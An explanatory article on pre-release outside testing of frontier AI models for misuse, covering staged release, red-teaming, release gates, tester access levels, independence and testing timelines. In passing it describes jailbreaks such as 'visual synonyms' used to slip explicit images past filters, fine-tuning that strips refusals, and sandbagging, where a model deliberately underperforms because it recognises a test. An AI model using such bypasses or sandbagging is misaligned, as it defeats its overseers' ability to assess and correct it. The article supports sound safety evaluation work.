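# Pre-release expert testing of frontier AI models for abuse, and whether release should depend on it

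## What is pre-release abuse testing?

Pre-release abuse testing means probing an AI model before the public can use it, to find out how much it would help someone trying to cause serious harm and how well its safeguards would hold up against them. Abuse, or misuse, is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as by planning a chemical attack, breaking into a network or flooding a forum with propaganda. Harm that a model causes without anyone asking for it is a separate problem with its own tests. Developers do much of the testing themselves, but they also bring in outsiders, because it takes a chemist to judge whether an answer about nerve agents would work. AI researchers have argued since at least 2019 about what should follow from the results, particularly whether a developer should delay a model's release until it has addressed the testers' findings.

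### The model, its weights and its safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to any input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study of openly published models, points out that training requires very large resources, while anyone can copy and redistribute published weights freely and indefinitely. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour.

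A safeguard is anything that stops a capable model from helping with harm. Refusal training changes the model's weights by fine-tuning it to decline certain requests. Filters on questions and answers, user monitoring and account checks run outside the model, on the developer's systems. Most large developers combine several safeguards so that if one fails, others still offer protection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth. Its November 2025 update cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

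### Closed release, open-weight release and the steps between

In a closed release, people use the model through a service that the developer runs, so the developer can watch for abuse, quickly tighten a filter, ban an account or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download and cannot take them back. "Open-source" is a stricter term because it traditionally requires the code and data as well, and many models that their developers call open don't include them.

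There are intermediate positions. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels:

| Level | What outsiders receive | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few chosen samples | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Larger or fuller versions over time | The size and date of each step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
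| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Who uses it, and for what | Midjourney |
| API (a connection for other software) | Programmed queries, sometimes fine-tuning | Rate limits, tracking of users, access | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Very little | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | Nothing | BigScience's BLOOM |

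Greater openness lets more people audit a model and study its flaws, and it keeps power from concentrating in a few rich companies, but it also makes controls harder to enforce. For abuse, the biggest difference is between offering a model through an API and letting people download it, because the developer can't revoke access to a downloaded model. A developer can vet the people who download, but Solaiman considers this an unreliable technical barrier because researchers share files within their circles. Licence terms are also weak. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

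Staged release moves a model along the gradient on a schedule, and the schedule can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

A model's place on the gradient also doesn't determine how many people can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources to run a system, find it usable and get something useful out of it. A free chat window may reach far more people than a model file too large to run on any home computer, although the file gives a skilled attacker more freedom.

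### GPT-2: releasing a model in stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that predicted the next word in a text and could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI withheld that version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abusive posts. The company called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

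It published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. (It had first given these sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) The full model followed on 5 November, nine months after the first version. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions under legal agreements: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. This was outside testing before release, but most of the testers studied effects on readers and society, and few tried to break the models.

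Cornell's researchers asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The average score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version. It was comparing the model with the one it had released just before, as developers have in later release decisions. The weakness of this approach is that a series of small increases can add up to a large one that nobody assessed as a whole. Middlebury's team fine-tuned GPT-2 to generate propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that the feared abuse was feasible.

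It is harder to say whether anyone was attempting misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the process, that they had seen some discussion of misuse on public forums, which had declined by mid-May, and no sign of working tools. They conceded that such monitoring detects amateurs and mid-level operators much better than state-backed groups. For most of those months, the public had access only to the smaller models.

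Critics doubted that the delay achieved anything. In Axios's *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), Sam Bowman of New York University said it slowed research "without actually having a real long-term safety impact". Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, thought the dangers were still too remote to justify withholding any research. Others called the delay a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated an open version of GPT-2, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model hindered countermeasures more than it hindered copying, because such models were the best available detectors of their own output. Defenders mostly valued the delay as a precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research association that included OpenAI, called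 it a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to replicate but might set a valuable example for later ones. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, later wrote that many machine-learning researchers were critical, while policy specialists mostly approved.

The critics were largely right about replication. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model, and Cohen's version was public before the month ended. So OpenAI was alone in having such a model for about six months at most. But it had acknowledged in its February announcement that some researchers could reproduce the work. It said it aimed to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. By that modest standard, the experiment roughly succeeded. We cannot learn much from it about a model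 that could do grave harm, because GPT-2 probably could not.

### GPT-4: calling in the experts

OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before the public had any access to it. It finished training the model in August 2022, began recruiting the experts that month, and launched the model in March 2023. The more than 50 experts worked in fields including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes a "system card" on the model's dangers, describes rounds of testing in which the company guessed where the risks were highest, had people test those areas, added protections and had people test again. This is red-teaming, in which people or programs play the adversary and look for harmful behaviour. Later outside tests have grown more formal, with set stages and written terms of access.

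In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that the testing was not a comprehensive evaluation. It chose the experts largely for their academic or industry background, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected what they looked for. The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. This concerns autonomous behaviour more than abuse, but the test conditions matter for both. The centre could not fine-tune the model and had access only to earlier versions saved during training. The released model was better in some relevant respects, such as the length of text it could handle. The centre found the versions it tested ineffective at the task, but OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on the final model, with the centre's own fine-tuning.

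### Can it help, will it help, and is that acceptable?

Testers and developers can ask three different things about a model, and GPT-4 shows why it pays to keep them apart.

A capability evaluation measures how much a model can help a user, leaving its safeguards aside. Testers assessing the risks of nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They finished their research sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours and without loss of accuracy. But its longer, multi-step answers were often vague or wrong, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities and draft convincing phishing messages, but it was poor at writing code to exploit the flaws it found.

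A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get harmful help despite a model's protections. OpenAI compared GPT-4-early, which had been through little safety work, with GPT-4-launch, the public version. When a prompt asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home, GPT-4-early continued the text and GPT-4-launch refused. The same happened with a request for a detailed way to launder money. So tests could correctly find GPT-4 worrying on capability and much better on safeguards. However, OpenAI chose these examples by hand, and in one of them, a request for disguised antisemitic speech, even GPT-4-launch produced a hostile sentence. The company described its protections as "brittle in some cases".

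The two results can differ because refusal training seems to change what a model will tell users much more than what it knows. OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exams before and after the training from human feedback that shaped its behaviour. Exams are different from weapons work, but the finding suggests that the knowledge stays in the weights. In a closed release, refusals and outside filters limit users' access to that knowledge. The capability result matters more for an open-weight release, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

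Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable takes judgement, and people who accept every test result can still disagree. The weapons testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 for such a purpose. A would-be attacker also needs materials and laboratory equipment, which are often hard to get. Whoever decides has to weigh the benefits of release against its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do without the model. When OpenAI decided on the second stage of GPT-2's release, it considered the evidence of misuse, the demand for beneficial uses and the likelihood that others would soon publish something similar.

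### Gates, and what it means to correct a flaw

A gate is a rule that forbids releasing a model until it meets stated test conditions. Proposals called gates differ greatly in who can enforce them.

The weakest arrangement is the advisory test, which barely restricts release. Experts report what they find and the developer decides how to respond, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

A developer can go further by publishing a threshold, a level of capability or risk fixed in advance, and promising to add safeguards or halt if a model reaches it. Such promises depend on the company that makes them. Özcan and colleagues observe that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models, as of mid-2025, without any public assessment against its own safety framework. They also observe that one company may publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

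Under a required test with publication, the law requires the developer to test the model and publish the results, but the developer still decides whether to release it. Outsiders can then at least see when a company releases a model despite evidence against doing so. Rules of this general kind are still rare. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, says in its summary of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report that a small number of regulatory regimes have begun to require some risk-management practices by law.

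In the strongest form, an outside body must agree before a model is released. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested an early version with less power than a veto, in which a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors would decide who gets early access to a model. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering report.

A rule that delays release must also say when release can go ahead, and "until the flaws are corrected" can mean three things. The strictest reading is that the model no longer does the harmful thing. This may be out of reach for a general-purpose model, since Solaiman and colleagues thought it difficult or impossible to reduce the potential for misuse to zero without giving up some of the flexibility that makes a language model useful. A looser reading is that the developer has reduced the risk below a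 threshold, so the flaw remains but is rarer or harder to exploit. This works only if somebody has set the threshold beforehand, and nobody had done so for GPT-2. In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a working detector of machine-written text would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. In November its own detector managed about 95%, which OpenAI called too low for use without other checks, but it still published the full model.

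Under the third reading, the developer contains the flaw by limiting who has access, as OpenAI did when it let research partners study the full GPT-2 while the public had smaller versions. Containment can begin immediately, even if nobody knows how to fix the model. But it lasts only while the developer controls the weights, so a developer that plans to publish them can use containment only to postpone the decision.

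## How does an outside test run, and what do testers see?

Developers organise outside tests in different ways, and no international standard fixes the order of the steps. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides a red-teaming campaign into four steps: picking testers to suit the harms of most concern, deciding which versions of the model they will use, giving them instructions and a way to record what they find, and turning those records into tests that OpenAI can run again. A full assessment starts earlier, when the developer sets its thresholds, and ends later, with a decision on release. A bad result or a new version of the model can force people to repeat earlier steps.

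### Choosing the harms, the thresholds and the version

The developer's own staff usually start by asking what could go wrong, whom it would hurt and who would be behind it, which is called threat modelling. OpenAI generally leaves this to internal teams because they see the first test results and know how the company built the model. Their answers determine which outside experts the developer invites. For its image generator DALL-E 3, for example, OpenAI was more concerned about misleading pictures and bias than about the scientific and cyber dangers it had stressed with GPT-4. The outside experts can then add harms that the staff overlooked, and the developer has to plan tests for those too.

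How much an answer helps an abuser depends on what the abuser already knows. An answer about growing a virus might be useless to a virologist but very useful to a determined beginner. OpenAI asked specialists to try biological scenarios on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online for its user, and to score how much the guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this as a check on the company's own claims about how far the models could help novices.

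The developer also needs to set its thresholds at this stage, before anyone has seen a result that would be expensive to act on. OpenAI sets them in its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company that wants to release the model therefore also decides how much danger is acceptable. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, concluded that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold people accountable for the risks that testers discover.

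Next, the developer chooses which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to give the testers. A version with no safeguards reveals the underlying risk early enough for the developer to respond, but a model at that stage is harder to use and may seem less capable than it will be after further training. A version with all its safeguards is closer to what the public will get, but it may still lack the monitoring and account bans that the developer will apply to the live service. The model may also improve between the test and the release, as GPT-4 did.

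### From the first prompts to the release decision

Testing can begin with automated screening. A program gives the model a large set of prompts or tasks, and software, sometimes another AI model, grades the results. These tests are easy to repeat and show where human experts should spend their time. Both developers and outside organisations run them. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own, gave 170 tasks to OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Testers who see a strange score may first check their own test setup. METR reviewed the model's failures, identified seven problematic tasks, and found that leaving them out raised its estimate of the model's ability by more than a quarter.

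Expert probing takes longer. Specialists try to carry a harmful plan from beginning to end and note where the model gives real step-by-step help and where it only summarises what is easy to find. OpenAI gave its biology panel a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, however harmful. This is a capability evaluation; OpenAI uses the term "red-teaming" only for attacks on particular safeguards. If the experts' findings put the model over a threshold, the developer should strengthen its protections before going further.

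Testing safeguards requires the version of the model that has them, and people with different skills. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for what appears to be GPT-5. Some examined what the model could do, while others, including the research group FAR.AI, focused on jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The UK AI Security Institute did both. When a jailbreak works, the developer's engineers return to the safeguards. For example, testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found they could get sexually explicit pictures past the defences with "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before launch.

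Testers then report their findings. OpenAI asks each of them to record the prompts and the model's replies, the type of harm, a severity rating (often low, medium or high) and the reasoning behind the rating. The company decides whether each example breaks an existing rule, calls for a new one or is acceptable. Ahmad and colleagues admit that testers and developers may disagree about what counts as safe. A developer may therefore conclude that a flaw the tester considers grave doesn't need fixing.

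*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that contracts require testers to tell the developer about any dangerous dual-use capability within a set number of hours, rather than waiting for the final report. The paper comes from RUSI, a British defence and security institute, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from the AI companies. Google supported the work.

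After each repair, the model is tested again, which may lead to more repairs. When outside testers had exposed gaps in DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the language model handling users' requests either refused the bad ones or rewrote them sufficiently before they reached the image generator. This turned a few human discoveries into a test that OpenAI could run on every later version. But OpenAI ran the retest itself, and a model that resists variations on a known attack may still fail against a new one. Bringing the original testers back after the repair is safer, if there is time.

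The developer decides whether to release the model, and OpenAI's published contract terms don't give testers the power to stop a launch. The developer can also give a small group early access. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to apply to use its next frontier models before the public. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes such independent evaluators from two other groups that want early access, governments and cybersecurity defenders. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 has reinforced the government's claim to see models first. Defenders use the model to do a job and may never report on its safeguards, so a release to them doesn't amount to another round of testing.

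### Levels of access

Testers' findings depend heavily on how much access the developer gives them. With black-box access, the shallowest kind, testers can only send prompts and read the replies. This can reveal obvious dangers, but there are so many possible prompts that the results depend on which ones testers happen to try. Refusals can also hide what a model is able to answer, so OpenAI has let cybersecurity and biology testers use its models both with and without safeguards.

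Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This raw reasoning can show whether a poor answer comes from a lack of ability or from something else, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse because it recognises a test. METR (2026) had access to the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, and saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, which someone reading only the final answers could have missed.

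With deeper access, testers can fine-tune the model, which can bring out abilities that no prompt had revealed. This matters especially when users will also be able to fine-tune it. Testers may also receive internal documents about the training data, the developer's own test results or the design of its filters. The deepest access lets them examine or alter the model's internal workings while it runs, and perhaps hold the weights themselves.

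Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide testers' access into three levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) consists of basic information and black-box access, which here includes a version of the model without refusals, its reasoning traces and the ability to switch filters off. They think it suits minor updates and models that pose little risk. AL2 adds fine-tuning, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests. It is meant for models much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 adds full access to the model's internal activity, complete internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data.

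The scheme is meant to fill a gap in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. It matches AL1 to the code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to processes that are "more innovative". The paper acknowledges that people can reasonably read the code differently, and that its account of what companies provide relies only on public information.

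Hurel and colleagues approached the same question from the security side, using a matrix to rate each type of access against a list of dangers: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, access that continues after it should have ended, and use of the model as a weapon. A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. "Medium" means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table below combines the two frameworks.

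| What testers receive | What it can reveal | Access level | Main security costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Obvious dangerous abilities and jailbreaks | AL1 | Bypassing of safeguards (high); copying the model through mass querying (medium) |
| A version with safeguards reduced | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | AL1 | A dishonest tester could use it in an attack (no separate rating) |
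| Raw reasoning traces | Whether a poor answer reflects inability, refusal or sandbagging | AL1 | Rated together with ordinary queries |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that prompts fail to bring out | AL2 | Tampering, bypassing of safeguards, use as a weapon (all high) |
| Internal test results | Blind spots in the developer's testing | AL1 to AL3, in growing detail | Accidental exposure (high) |
| Details of the training data | Dangerous knowledge the model may have learned | Mainly AL1 and AL3 | Reconstruction of the model's abilities, accidental exposure (both high) |
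| Internal activity and weights | Abilities and weaknesses invisible from outside | AL3 | Theft, accidental exposure (both high) |

The RUSI paper takes its access levels from Charnock and colleagues, but the two frameworks differ in places. Hurel and colleagues put raw reasoning traces in AL2 and count the weights as part of AL3. Charnock and colleagues put the traces in AL1 and note that a developer can offer deep access through an API while keeping the weights on its servers. A company's promise of "AL1 access" could therefore include the reasoning traces or leave them out, so testers should ask which it means.

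Ordinary queries are rated "high" for bypassing safeguards, but if the developer is about to sell the same service to millions of people, letting a few testers in a month earlier adds little risk. The concern is more serious when testers get something the public never will, such as a version without refusals. Fine-tuning is rated poorly because someone with write access could plant a hidden flaw in the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend a sandbox, where testers work on an isolated copy and can't plant a flaw in the version that goes on sale.

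We have little evidence on how often testers cause security failures. Most of the incidents in the RUSI paper did not involve safety evaluators, and the paper acknowledges that some of its threats are hypothetical. In the most relevant case, from February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This shows why developers are reluctant to hand over weights, but it is a weak argument against access through an API, which gives the tester no file to leak. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and believe that ordinary precautions from other industries would deal with most of the risk, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of what each person did and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. They judge that companies can clearly provide AL2 already.

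The evidence for the benefits of the deepest access is also incomplete. It comes mostly from openly published models, where researchers have used internal access to find harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this on a closed frontier model. Yet one of the situations for which they recommend AL3 is when release depends on test results. A strict rule tying release to those results would therefore rely either on a kind of testing that no outside evaluator is known to have tried on closed frontier models, or on shallower tests that are more likely to miss something.

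### Individual specialists, private evaluators and state institutes

Individual specialists bring knowledge of laboratory work, a country's politics or the law that a developer may lack. They are well suited to exploring a new kind of product that has no reliable test yet. But their findings depend on the instructions they receive and the time they can spare from other jobs. Ahmad and colleagues say that people who spend days thinking like an attacker and reading vile material can suffer for it, and that those who see a model early may also gain an advantage over rivals in research or business. They add that as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an advanced answer is dangerous.

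Private evaluators can develop methods and apply them to successive models, so their results can be compared over time. They tend to specialise: SecureBio in biology, Irregular in cybersecurity, Apollo Research in models that scheme against their developers, and METR in autonomous work. A reassuring report from one of them may therefore not cover other risks. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR judged the risk from the abilities it studied to be low, but stated that it had not assessed misuse or help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

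The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that such institutes have the advantage of access to national-security information. That access could be decisive when a tester must judge whether a model has described a weapon correctly, since a private evaluator may have no lawful way to check. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. CAISI made further testing agreements in May 2026 and has carried out more than 40 evaluations.

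Both institutes test cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and both have had unusually good access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of their filters, details of the design and known weaknesses, and the scores the filters assigned. CAISI has also worked on the security of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In July 2025 its specialists searched ChatGPT Agent for new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI called a preliminary step.

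Their priorities differ, however. The US government refocused CAISI on national security in 2025, and its mandate now includes looking for back doors and foreign influence in the AI systems of US adversaries. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, so a company could formally decline to take part, as it could with METR. But a government can apply pressure in ways that a private evaluator can't.

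### How independent are the testers?

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline. Separating payment from results removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that relies on the income, or on an invitation to test the next model, still has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. Declining payment doesn't entirely solve this, because the developer still controls access. Some testers also have a financial stake in the developer. One of the nine teams on the Future of Life Institute's list came from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

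The developer and the testers share control over the scope. OpenAI describes the evaluations it commissions from outside laboratories as open-ended, with each team using its own methods. But the company generally decides which dangers to prioritise, which version to supply and when the test must finish. Testers also depend on the developer for facts they can't check. METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR published a summary of these assurances, said it had not independently verified them, and assumed they were true.

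The developer has most control over publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require testers to submit any publication for its written approval. They class the output of non-public models, and testers' own work based on it, as confidential. "Non-public" covers any version or snapshot that the company has not released by the proposed publication date. Under that definition, a finding about a version with its safeguards removed could stay confidential after launch, because the public never receives that version. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

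The restrictions seem to have been lighter in practice than the contracts allow. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, with an informal understanding that they would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone. METR reports that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that the redactions in its earlier report on GPT-5 covered details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and background to an interim report, and that none of them affected the findings. Still, METR warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and that nobody should treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Outsiders can't tell whether a report's writers softened it in advance to get it through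 review.

Testers can escape this control by working without the company. METR's *Evaluation reports* labels each study as either a "partnership" or one with "no company involvement". By November 2025, three studies had no company involvement, all of them on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody at those companies had to approve the results. But testing that depends on public weights comes too late to influence their release.

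Testers need legal protection as well as editorial freedom, because developers' terms of use normally forbid trying to extract weapons advice from a model or break its filters. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree on liability waivers or a safe harbour, which is a promise not to penalise people for good-faith research. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published cover publication and confidentiality but include no such promise. A contract would protect only the testers who sign it, so an independent researcher who finds a flaw from an ordinary account would need a public commitment from the company.

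### How long testers get

The EU code considers at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, appropriate for most kinds of serious risk and most methods of testing. Companies have often allowed much less time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the figures deserve some caution.

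| Model and release date | Tester | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before launch |
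| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, covering two checkpoints |

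These examples may not be typical, because nobody has published the testing periods for many other releases that had outside testers. The examples also involve different companies, testers and kinds of work, so they can't establish a trend.

Testers spend part of any access period setting up their software, waiting for fixes and writing reports, so they test for fewer days than they have access. A later checkpoint may take up more of the period. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model 20 business days later, on 7 August. That is the same length as the period in the EU code. But METR's evaluation took three weeks, and it had delivered preliminary results by 1 August. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included as few as two or three days of red-teaming. The length of an access period also doesn't show how many people were working.

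A short window also limits what testers can investigate. Charnock and colleagues think one to three weeks is enough to find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but usually too short to design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a failed run. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, with the launch set for 5 February. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one from Apollo. Giving no assessment was probably more useful to readers than a hurried all-clear.

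Giving testers more time can delay a launch and occupy the developer's staff. It also makes the model more likely to change before the test is over, so that the most thorough results apply to a version that no longer exists. OpenAI avoided that problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by giving METR the final checkpoint. But testers can only examine the final version at length if the developer finishes it and then waits to release it.

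### Who has the capacity to test?

More time and access would help only if enough people could use them. OpenAI warns that its form of red-teaming takes so much money and staff time that smaller organisations may not be able to do it at scale. Developers can also support only so many outside teams, because each needs secure accounts, documents and someone to answer its questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison officer for each evaluation and standard terms, so that the two sides don't lose limited time to negotiating.

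Testers must also be able to contain the models they test. Irregular meant to run one set of cybersecurity tests without internet access, but OpenAI reports that a configuration error let the models online. As models get better at attacking computers, evaluators need stronger security to run the tests, and small groups may struggle to afford it.

Some tests are too demanding for almost anyone outside the leading companies to run. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make them through further training. It decided not to ask outsiders to repeat the experiment, reasoning that few had the computing infrastructure or the expertise. Instead, it shared its methods and results with outside reviewers over several weeks, changed some of the procedure on their advice, and gave reasons where it rejected their suggestions. The reviewers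 could catch mistakes in the experiment, but they had no results of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

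## How do experts measure a model's help to wrongdoers?

Testers try to estimate a model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have. They infer it from safer tests, because a fully realistic one would require someone to prepare an attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year of work, describes four methods: question sets that software can grade, open-ended probing by specialists, trials that compare people with and without the model, and tasks that the model carries out itself.

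The institute starts with automated tests, which take a few days to run. If these show a worrying gain in the model's ability, staff spend a week or two on manual work. If the gain is large, they move on to full expert probing and perhaps a trial with human participants, which can take several weeks. The institute described this process as an ideal it was still working towards, and it didn't know how well the automated tests predict the results of the slower ones. A misleadingly low score in the first round could therefore end an investigation too soon.

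### Exam questions with expert scores to beat

The best-known exam in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profit SecureBio published in 2025. It asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists learn this largely through practice, so textbook knowledge isn't enough to answer well. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing seldom works.

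According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the experts whose scores serve as the baseline had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading virologists averaged 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialties.

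When models still did worse than experts, these exams offered easy reassurance, because a model that couldn't match a virologist on paper probably couldn't replace one in the laboratory. A researcher who worked on a later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that models now beat experts on most biology exams, so the exams alone can no longer rule out the danger. But a high score doesn't establish the danger either, because answering a well-written question is only a small part of carrying out a project.

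The scores are also easy to misread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 VCT questions that don't need images. It puts the full test at 279 questions, while the newspaper puts it at 322. Scores on such different sets of questions aren't directly comparable. Beam was also tested on a related SecureBio exam, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists. Beam came first, but only one percentage point separated the top five models, so the exam does little to help a developer judge which of the five is most dangerous.

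Models do much worse when they have to produce a complete plan. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether they could design experiments in molecular cloning, the routine laboratory work of joining and copying pieces of DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27.0% of the tasks that asked for a full protocol. It failed 14 of the 50 tasks on all ten attempts. It usually had the basic knowledge but made errors of judgement, such as leaving out a control needed to interpret the result. *BenchBench-Cloning* warns that the answers are convincing enough to mislead the people most likely to rely on them.

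Asking a model the same question several times makes it more likely that at least one answer is right, but the user still has to recognise the right one. An experienced biologist might notice that a plan lacks a necessary control and discard it, while a beginner could spend weeks following it. The same model may therefore help experts far more than novices, and a single exam score can't measure this difference.

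### Specialists who probe for a harmful plan

Expert probing lets a specialist follow up a vague answer, challenge a mistake or change direction, which a fixed question set doesn't allow. The AI Security Institute uses two versions. In one, specialists take a scenario, such as a particular crime, and check whether the model can help with each step. In the other, they start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far they can get with the model's help.

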